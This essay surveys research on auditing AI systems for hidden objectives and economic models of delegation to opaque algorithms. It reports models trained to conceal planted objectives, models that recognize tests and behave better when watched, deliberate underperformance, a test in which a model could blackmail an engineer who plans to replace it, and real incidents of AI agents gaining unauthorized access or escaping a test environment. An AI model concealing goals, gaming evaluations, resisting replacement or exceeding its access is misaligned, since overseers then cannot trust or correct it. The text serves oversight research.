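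Sampling takes less computation but can miss the relevant passage. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In some of these transcripts, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, but the verbalizer detected suspicion less often than simply reading the text did. The 50 sampled points mostly fell elsewhere in responses thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of activity right next to that passage did not mention a test.

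These methods may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot describe its own backdoor, although other tools can detect the trigger. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that their tracing method would miss a dangerous computation, so a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

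## Audits that try to establish an AI system's objective

Researchers can test how well audits work by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. If auditors usually succeed, then finding nothing in another model is better evidence that it has no hidden objective. These experiments also test Brunnermeier's claim that outsiders cannot verify an AI system's objective, at least for objectives that researchers know how to plant.

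### Four teams and one concealed objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, whether or not its responses served the user. They first trained it on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits. Further training taught it to conceal the objective when questioned.

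Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not.

The successful teams provoked odd behavior in the model's replies, looked for revealing features inside the network, and searched the training data. The invented documents in that data described the reward models' flaws in plain English, so a team that found them had much of the answer. Auditors of an ordinary system cannot expect its training data to describe its objective so openly.

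With only four teams, the experiment gives little evidence about which kind of access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the black-box team. The other three teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show which of the two they needed. One team's failure also does not show that black-box audits cannot work. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique in which auditors have a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because the model may reveal things there that it has learned to hide as an assistant.

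### What each kind of access adds

Auditors can have several kinds of access, and may have more than one at once.

| Kind of access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs that the auditor chooses |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate results as well, such as the probability of each possible output |
| White-box | The weights and the values inside the network |
| Training data | The examples that shaped the weights |
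| Company records | Logs, internal reports and the knowledge of staff |

Companies resist giving out more than black-box access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, therefore asked whether auditors can make up for limited access with other resources. They trained small networks, called probes, to carry out audits with different amounts of three resources: access to the model's layers (ℓ), the number of queries (n), and the size of the probe (p). For each combination they recorded

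P(ℓ, n, p) = the best score that any of their probe designs achieved with those resources.

If two combinations of resources have the same P, an auditor who is refused one resource can ask for more of another. P is a lower limit on what auditors could achieve, since a better design may exist.

The value of access depended on the task. Auditors estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups of people gained more from extra queries and larger probes than from seeing inside the classifier. Seeing inside was decisive when they had to work out whether a developer had reported the classifier's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. In detecting lies by four language models, most of the improvement came from access to the first hidden layer, and deeper access added little. When the probes were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training data,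 more access did not always help.

A lender's regulator could apply the first result directly by asking for more test applications instead of the lender's weights. But Goyal and colleagues trained each probe on examples they had already labeled with the right answer. An auditor looking for a system's objective has no such examples unless a researcher has planted the objective.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

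In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for auditors to investigate, planting each of 14 behaviors with four different training procedures. Some behaviors are close to objectives, such as secretly trying to make users emotionally attached, while others are only habits, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. All the models were also trained not to confess.

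The auditor was another language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Unlike human teams, it could repeat an audit without remembering the answer. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 audits per set. Each audit ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them described the planted behavior.

| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits (%) |
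|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Choosing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Altering internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

The helper was another language model that produced many varied prompts for the auditor. Without it, the three most successful techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, because the auditor often used them badly or not at all. The auditor never asked a model to continue raw text in two-thirds of the audits where it could have.

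The best tools needed no access to the network's internals, which seems to contradict the experiment with four teams. White-box tools, which use those internals, helped with some models. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the auditor discovered the skepticism in 1 of 16 audits through ordinary conversation, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that listed the features active inside the network. But on the models with the strongest training in concealment, white-box tools on average made the auditor slightly less successful.

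These results depend on the auditor's skill as well as the information available. One planted behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The feature tool pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) found that changing a model's internal values often exposed substantial bias where tests of its inputs and outputs had found little. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

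How a model acquired its behavior mattered about as much as the tools. Audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on average with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training in concealment. The average was 22.2 percent for the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behavior and had stronger training in concealment. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested its auditing methods only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate their reliability.

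### False alarms

Because the auditor gets ten guesses, these success rates overstate how well it would do in practice. A regulator with ten suspicions, at most one of them correct, would still have to find out which one to act on. Every model in the set also had a planted behavior, so the success rates do not show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

There are signs that it would do so fairly often. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal values to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these false confessions. Auditors also misread real evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described the model that grew increasingly enthusiastic, but the auditor mistook its enthusiasm for a habit of pleasing the user.

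Knowing what to look for can help auditors detect a hidden objective, but it can also increase false alarms. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits detected a narrow hidden loyalty only when auditors already knew whom the model favored. When auditors knew exactly what to look for, untrained models could also look disloyal. Checks of the training data did find the loyalty.

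### Planted and unplanned objectives

Researchers usually plant a behavior by giving a finished model a short course of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, recognizable part of the network's internal activity. An objective that developed gradually over all of training might leave more diffuse traces, which would make it harder to find.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model with a planted behavior should reliably show that behavior, remain about as capable as the original model, and otherwise write and process text much as the original does. According to the paper, the report on the four-team experiment gave figures only for how often the behavior appeared. Those figures therefore don't show whether the model had other peculiarities that made the teams' work easier.

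Anthropic has described some misalignment that nobody planted. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. An auditor who looked only for a secret long-term goal might find nothing, because the model was trying to complete the task it had been given and gave too little weight to the harm.

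Researchers can also plant only objectives that people can express. They have to describe an objective before they can write documents or examples that teach it, and someone has to compare the auditor's guess with that description. The experiments therefore leave out the case that concerns Brunnermeier most, in which the objective depends on categories that people do not have. Success at finding an objective that fits in one English sentence would not show that auditors could handle this case, although failure suggests that it would be at least as difficult.

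### When a model recognizes the test

An auditor uses a model's behavior in tests to predict its behavior in use. The prediction fails if the model responds differently when it detects a test, as the one that Santos-Grueiro trained does.

Suppose one model in ten has a harmful objective. A test catches 90 percent of harmful models, and harmless ones always pass. Among 1,000 models, 900 harmless and 10 harmful ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 1.1 percent chance of being harmful. Now suppose harmful models recognize the test 80 percent of the time and always behave well when they do. Of the 100 harmful models, 80 pass because they recognize the test, and 2 of the other 20 pass because the test fails to catch them. A model that passes now has an 82 in 982 chance of being harmful, or about 8.4 percent. The auditor's estimate before the test was 10 percent, so a pass provides almost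 no information.

A model may recognize a test and still act as it would otherwise. To estimate how much recognition affects an audit's results, an auditor needs to know how often the model recognizes tests and how its behavior changes when it does. Counting only the cases where the model writes that it suspects a test underestimates how often it recognizes them. The verbalizers described earlier found signs of suspicion in several evaluations where the model had never written that it suspected anything.

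How often models recognize tests depends on the model, the test and the method of measurement, but recognition is common enough for evaluators to doubt companies' results. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's recognition of tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment (METR, 2026). In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

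Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three incidents from July and a fourth found later by the company. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. A model that believes nothing it does is real may take actions it would otherwise refuse. Making a test look artificial can therefore hide bad behavior in one model and provoke it in another.

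Even a model that never recognizes a test may have learned from similar ones. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. She adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

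### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies must make decisions about new models without knowing what an audit should find. Anthropic's August report assessed the risk that misalignment in its models would lead to catastrophe. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's argument has several layers:

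- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, but that Anthropic has not discovered, is very unlikely.
- Misalignment that appears only in some contexts is unlikely to do much harm, partly because safeguards would probably limit it.

The second layer rests on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. These four sources of evidence are not fully independent. If the tests could miss a hidden objective in the current models, they could have missed one in earlier models too, so the company's good experience with those models would be weaker evidence.

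Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

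It is possible to accept the conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it, because a catastrophe of this kind needs several things to go wrong together. Let C mean that a model is capable of causing it covertly, M that the model is misaligned in a way that would lead it to do so, and F that the safeguards fail. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(M | C) × P(F | C and M).

As a hypothetical example, if evaluators can show that P(C) is at most 1 percent, the risk is at most 1 percent even if they know nothing about the model's objective or the safeguards. If P(C) rises to 50 percent, the product of the other two probabilities must be no more than 2 percent to keep the risk at or below 1 percent. Evaluators would then need good evidence about the objective or the safeguards, which Jurkovic and colleagues found lacking. This is why an argument from limited capability has to be replaced as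 models improve.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave the models' limited capability an important role in judging the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also raised the possibility of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal.

Limits on capability are also becoming harder to demonstrate. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested could not, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks alone. Other evidence suggested that its progress roughly followed the existing trend. These results do not refute Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, because skill at software is different from the ability to cause harm unnoticed. But evaluators may also struggle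 to establish an upper limit on covert capabilities, and a model that deliberately performed badly would make this harder.

### Evidence that companies withhold

Some of the evidence that auditors lack already exists in a form they could understand, such as Anthropic's unpublished examples of monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues knew what to conclude once they had read these examples. Readers of the public report did not have the examples, which is ordinary asymmetric information between a company and outsiders.

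Goyal and colleagues describe a stricter set of limits at OpenAI. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. OpenAI could have removed all of these restrictions by changing the terms, because none of them came from the difficulty of understanding a neural network.

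A company may also have evidence that it has not examined. Anthropic found its first three cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then ran an initial search of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

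### Evidence that nobody can yet interpret

Evidence can also remain unclear after everyone has seen it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

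Publishing that evidence would have let outsiders join the debate but would not have settled it. The debate was also about the speed of research, which people can describe in ordinary terms. The uncertainty therefore shows that full disclosure may not be enough, but not that anyone lacked the necessary concepts.

One can separate the two obstacles by asking whether the company's own staff know the answer. If they do, the obstacle for outsiders is access. If the staff have examined everything and still do not know, access will only put outsiders in the same position. Anthropic has said that its models might recognize tests more often than it believes, which is an example of the second case. Another example is the question of which objective explains a model's behavior when, as the theory of inferring objectives predicts, several fit equally well.

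The companies' uncertainty supports Brunnermeier's claim that disclosure alone cannot verify an objective, but not yet the stronger claim that people lack the concepts to understand one. Staff may be unsure because they have run too few tests, because the model behaves differently in tests, or because their tools miss part of the computation. Better methods could solve each of these problems without anyone having to learn a new concept.

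### What the 2026 access agreements can change

Outside evaluators' access improved considerably during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its evaluators had access to internal models, their unedited chains of thought and other non-public information.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. According to a report by the journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company has given them equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators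 have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The October review came from an earlier agreement and did not include this access. METR's November work on research acceleration did involve extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This access therefore did not prevent METR from disagreeing with the company in public.

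In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments mainly as tests that confirm or add to the evidence for its claims about capabilities and safeguards. Assessors who work inside the company are better placed to find evidence that its staff did not think to offer.

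These agreements could close much of the gap caused by withheld evidence, at least for the assessors. They can compare a company's public claims with its internal records, ask staff about unexplained results, and notice when a summary leaves out the worst examples. The public gets less information, and if a company redacts the most informative evidence, readers have to trust the assessor's judgment instead of the company's. METR's terms reduce this problem by letting METR disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on them. The arrangement still relies on the company's willingness to let assessors in, and on the assessors' willingness to criticize a company whose cooperation they need.

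It is less clear whether better access would help much with evidence that nobody can interpret. The AuditBench auditor had white-box tools and was looking for behaviors that researchers could state in a sentence, yet it failed in most audits of the hardest models. Experienced people at METR, with a company's records and more time, might do much better than a small language model. The companies could test this by planting objectives in copies of their own latest models, mixing in some unaltered copies, and asking embedded assessors to identify which were which. Varying the assessors' access to weights, training data and staff would show how much each helped, and the unaltered copies would show how often the assessors raised false alarms.

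## Economic models and market simulations of delegation to opaque systems

Regulators must decide which AI systems to allow, and on what terms, even when auditors cannot establish a system's objective. Economists study such decisions in mathematical models and simulated markets, where they set the rules and know each party's objective. Their results help test the policies that Brunnermeier proposes for a world of asymmetric understanding.

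### Overseeing a complex rule through a summary

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask whether a regulator should ban complex decision rules or allow them and check a simple summary of them. In their model, the regulator (the principal) oversees a lender (the agent), who builds a function f that predicts from an applicant's data, x, whether the applicant will repay. The regulator cannot process the whole function, so it sees only a linear regression of the predictions on a few variables, x_S, which gives each variable's average effect on the prediction. The regulator decides what these effects should be, and the lender may use any function whose summary matches.

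The model assumes that the lender minimizes the average squared gap between its predictions and what borrowers do, and that the summary is accurate. It also assumes that the regulator has the same knowledge of borrowers as the lender. This removes ordinary asymmetric information about the data, so the only obstacle left is the function's complexity. Under these assumptions, the lender chooses

f(x) = x_S′β_P + r_A(x),

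where β_P holds the effects that the regulator demands, and r_A is the part of the lender's own preferred function that the summary leaves out. The regulator therefore gets its way on everything in the summary, and the lender on everything else.

If the regulator instead allows only simple rules, it controls the whole rule but loses accuracy. Let f_A be the function the lender prefers and f_P the one the regulator prefers. Allowing complex rules is better for the regulator exactly when

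min_β E[(f_A − f_P − x_S′β)²] < min_β E[(f_P − x_T′β)²],

where S is the set of variables in the summary and T the set in the simple rule. The left side measures how much of the disagreement the summary misses. The right side measures how much of the regulator's own preferred rule a simple rule cannot reproduce. A ban on complex rules is therefore inefficient unless the disagreement is harder to summarize than the ideal rule itself.

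Suppose half of all applicants have defaulted before, and 30 percent in each group have a credit line secured on their home. In the lender's data, a credit line raises the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points for applicants with no past default and by 2 points for the others. The regulator is worried about a recession, in which credit lines would be a bad sign, so it wants both effects to be 10 points lower. The lender and the regulator agree about everything else. The table shows the average squared distance, in squared points, between the resulting scores and those the regulator would choose. The last column repeats the calculation for a regulator that wants the effects to be only 2 points lower.

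| Policy | Large disagreement | Small disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that uses only past default | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| Complex rule, summary covers past default | 21.00 | 0.84 |
| Complex rule, summary covers the credit line | 0 | 0 |

Banning complex rules is better than summarizing the wrong variable when the disagreement is large, but worse when it is small. The right summary is best in both cases because it covers the only thing in dispute. But a general-purpose explanation tool might well report past default instead. If a past default lowers the chance of repayment by 20 points, it accounts for far more of the variation in scores than the credit line does.

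### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested these ideas on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. A complex model used 518 variables to predict default within two years, while the simple rules and the summaries used five. In the first test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between the scores of minority and other applicants. The table shows the gap in approval rates when the lender accepts every applicant whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85 percent.

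| Scoring rule | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, summary aimed at group differences | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With either summary, the complex model was more accurate and more equal than the simple rules. The targeted summary almost closed the approval gap with little loss of accuracy.

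In the second test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. The researchers simulated the recession by assuming that 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. In the recession, the regulator's simple rule had an error of 0.175, compared with 0.156 for the complex model under either summary, so the choice of summary hardly mattered. The lender would also have preferred the complex model to the regulator's simple rule. But under the lender's own weighting of good and bad times, a simple rule of its own choosing would have had a slightly lower error (0.123) than the complex model (0.131).

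These results weaken the case for banning rules that people cannot fully translate into human terms, since a regulator may need to translate only the part in dispute. However, the regulator in the model knows what it disagrees with the lender about and has variables that describe it. If the conflict were over a category the regulator had no name for, it could not request a summary targeted at that conflict.

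The model also takes the complexity of the rule as given, but a firm can influence how explainable its algorithm is. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) studies this choice. Suppose a firm's algorithm has a 10 percent chance of breaking the rules, the regulator audits half of all firms, and the fine is $10 million. If audits catch 20 percent of violations by an opaque algorithm and 80 percent of those by an explainable one, the expected fine is $100,000 with the opaque algorithm and $400,000 with the explainable one. Explainability also helps the firm find and correct its own faults, but if this saves less than $300,000, the firm has a reason to keep its algorithm opaque.

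In Lambin and Raizonville's model, the threat of audits always encourages firms to invest in explainability if explainability does not make the audits more effective. If it does, firms may have an incentive to keep their algorithms opaque. Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can strengthen this incentive, because the regulator may then concentrate its audits where they are most likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville conclude that minimum standards of explainability, or even no audits, may work better in such cases.

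### Trading algorithms that learn restraint

When many institutions delegate at once, their systems also affect one another. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a new asset goes on sale each period and pays out its value at the end. Two AI traders know that value before everyone else. The other participants are noise traders, who place random orders, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the AI and noise traders.

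The two AI traders would earn more if both traded less. Suppose an asset usually worth $100 is worth $112 this period, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shares | 400 shares | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 shares | 300 shares | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 shares | 300 shares | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

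If both buy 400 shares, neither can gain by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. In a cartel, each would buy 300, but either could then gain by buying more.

Each AI trader used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs. The table has an entry, Q, for each of 15 order sizes in each of 3,100 situations, which depend on the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

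new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation),

with α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95. If the old estimate is 50, the profit is 4 and the best estimate in the next situation is 60, the new estimate is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 61 = 50.11. The traders chose their orders at random to begin with and gradually came to rely on their tables.

The trading programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Yet when there was little random trading, they earned about 10 percent more than competitive traders would have. That was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel.

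### Punishment and bad luck

With little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the two traders learned to punish each other by placing large orders after a sharp price move. After a moderate move, they placed small orders. Large orders had been profitable while both were still trading at random, but became less so once both relied on them. Through occasional experiments, the traders then found that small orders earned more after a moderate price move. Small orders also kept the next move moderate, which led the traders to keep placing them.

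Dou and colleagues checked this by adding an unexpected order to the market. An order equal to 0.25 percent of a trader's usual one caused no reaction. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all provoked similarly aggressive trading, which was much weaker by the second period. When they removed the last price from the traders' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little about the other trader's orders for punishment to work. The traders still kept their orders small, but because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a large order is worth 10 on average and a small one 8. After a lucky trade, a trader may estimate the large order at 15, but it will keep placing large orders and the estimate will drift back to 10. After an unlucky trade, the estimate may fall to 5. The trader then switches to small orders and seldom discovers its mistake. Luck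 affects the results of large orders more, so traders are more likely to abandon them in this way. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy.

Both mechanisms make prices less informative. In the example above, competition moves the price two-thirds of the way to the asset's value, while a cartel moves it only halfway. In the simulations, markets with more collusion also had greater mispricing and were less able to absorb large orders. With little random trading, each AI trader earned about 54 units on average, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. With heavy random trading, the traders' profits were similar, but those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

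The financial commentator Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*. He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves state that there was none. The objection is strongest for traders that hold back because of bad luck, since they do not respond to each other. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not call this collusion either. Other investors lose money whatever we call it, but the word matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law.

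These simulations show that harmful coordination can arise without intent, so regulators who look only for messages between traders would miss it. Brunnermeier cites them as evidence of collusion that nobody can explain or detect, including schemes to inflate a price and then sell, but they do not show this. The researchers could read every entry in the traders' tables, and they explained the behavior in ordinary economic terms. The traders also had no model of each other, and their assets expired after one period, which left no time to push up a price and sell later.

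### Language models as investors

Trading systems based on language models may behave differently. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared them with Q-learning systems in a simulated investment fund. Each investor decides whether to withdraw early or stay. Withdrawals by others make staying less attractive, so a fund can collapse simply because its investors expect it to.

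The Q-learning investors and the language models both withdrew when the fund's investments were weak and stayed when they were strong. At intermediate strengths, where either outcome could be self-fulfilling, the Q-learning investors all switched at the same point. The language models made different predictions about what the others would do, even with identical prompts, so some withdrew and others stayed.

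The researchers then added a risk of default without changing the average return. The language models reasoned about the average and behaved as before. The Q-learning investors withdrew too often because a few bad experiences discouraged them from staying, much as bad luck discouraged the simulated traders from placing large orders. When investors received slightly different private information about the fund, the language models agreed more closely on when to withdraw, while the Q-learning investors still tended to withdraw too often.

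Disagreement among language models might make collusion harder, but Anand and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which price-setting language models learned to collude in a repeated game. Anand and colleagues base part of their explanation for the disagreement on the models' chains of thought, which the hint experiments showed can leave out real influences.

### How far simulated traders resemble deployed ones

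Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. Their traders know each asset's value exactly and store what they learn in a table, whereas a real trading firm has uncertain information about thousands of assets. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues gave all the traders the same algorithm and settings, and considered this similarity helpful for collusion but not essential. In the later version, they also tried different learning rates.

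The simulated traders took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy. A program that traded once a second during New York trading hours would need more than three years to complete 20 million periods and more than 8,000 years to complete 50 billion. At a thousand trades a second, it would need from a few hours to eight and a half years, during which the market would have to stay much the same.

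Trading firms can avoid this delay by training in simulated markets, as hedge funds often do. A system trained this way learns to coordinate with its simulated rivals but may not coordinate with real ones. Dou and colleagues report that leading hedge funds are adopting AI and that regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. This shows that the technology is in use, but not that deployed systems collude.

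### What blunt rules can guarantee

Brunnermeier wants regulators and central banks to replace finely tuned rules with strict, simple ones, because every refinement gives a better-informed counterparty something else to exploit. Brunnermeier supports this with a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about a principal who does not know everything an agent could do.

Suppose an investor knows one strategy a manager could follow. It would earn $1 million on average and cost the manager $90,000 in effort. The investor offers 30 percent of whatever the manager earns. The known strategy would leave the manager with $300,000 − $90,000 = $210,000, so the manager will choose another only if it leaves them with at least as much. Any such strategy must earn at least $700,000 on average, because 30 percent of a smaller sum would be less than $210,000. The investor therefore keeps an average of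 at least 70 percent of $700,000, or $490,000, without knowing what else the manager might do. Carroll proved that, under the model's assumptions, no other type of contract guarantees more.

The guarantee holds even if the investor does not understand the manager's strategy, provided that the manager wants money and that earnings measure what the investor wants. The company that runs an AI system wants money, but the system itself may not. The theorem therefore supports simple profit-sharing with the company more than it supports simple instructions to the system. It supports blunt interest-rate rules only by analogy, since a central bank does not hire the traders who respond to its policy.

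Brunnermeier acknowledges that blunt rules penalize good and bad risks alike. Blattner and colleagues' condition helps to show when such rules are worth using despite this drawback. A complex rule with a targeted summary will usually be better if a regulator can identify what it and a bank disagree about, but otherwise a blunt rule may be the best available.

### Liability and human authorization

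Brunnermeier suggests reversing the burden of proof and making firms liable for outcomes when AI traders collude without messages or visible intent. A court would not have to interpret the system, but it would have to recognize a bad outcome. In the simulations, colluding traders earned about 10 percent more than competitive ones. A real court would not know the competitive profit, and a firm with better information would also earn more than its rivals. Blattner and colleagues similarly argue that in lending, results take time to appear and do not by themselves distinguish bad choices from bad luck. Fines based only on results may therefore make honest firms too cautious.

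Brunnermeier also proposes changes to markets that would make collusion harder, such as processing orders in batches at random times and publishing less detailed data. The simulations suggest these changes could work against punishment strategies, which disappeared when traders could not remember the last price. The changes might not help with collusion caused by bad luck, and Dou and colleagues warn that limiting algorithms' memory or complexity could make that kind worse by distorting what they learn.

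Another proposal is to require human approval for large transactions. If people must approve too many, they stop reading them, and if they approve too few, the system acts unchecked when it matters most. Brunnermeier also notes a deeper problem, which is that a person who cannot understand a transaction approves it blindly, so approval restores liability but not control. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because the person can still check the amount, the counterparty and the firm's total exposure, and personal liability gives them a reason to refuse anything too large, although automatic limits could perform those checks equally well.

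### Separate venues

Brunnermeier would also divide financial markets into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue failed, people could still trade in the other one, and they would keep the skills to do so. Regulators could shut down AI trading without stopping all trade. In a single market, shutting down the algorithms would remove most of the buyers and sellers and could make a crisis worse.

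Regulators could enforce this without interpreting any trading system, at least if they defined the slow venue by speed. Excluding AI altogether would be much harder, since a person can type in an order that an AI system recommended.

The drawback is that each venue has fewer participants. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion was generally stronger with fewer informed traders, so isolating the AI traders could increase collusion if few firms ran them. But a slow venue might protect investors who ignore news, who lost the most in some of the simulations. Simulating the two venues together would be a useful test of the proposal, but nobody has done it yet.

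### Central banks that roll dice

Central banks often leave it unclear whether they would rescue a failing institution, so that none can count on it. Brunnermeier expects AI systems to infer the hidden policy from a central bank's past behavior. The bank could then reliably stay unpredictable only by randomizing its decisions within limits announced in advance.

Suppose a fund can make a bet that gains $100 million if the central bank steps in with a rescue and loses $150 million if it does not. A fund that can predict rescues will bet only when one is coming. If the central bank decides at random and the chance of a rescue is 50 percent, the bet loses $25 million on average. The bet loses money on average whenever that chance is below 60 percent, however well the fund understands the central bank.

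Randomization prevents traders from predicting a policy, but the central bank must still be willing to follow the draw. Brunnermeier describes how authorities intervened in the 2008 crisis and again when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, because promises not to intervene are not credible in an emergency. If traders expect a central bank to ignore a draw that forbids a rescue, they will bet as before.

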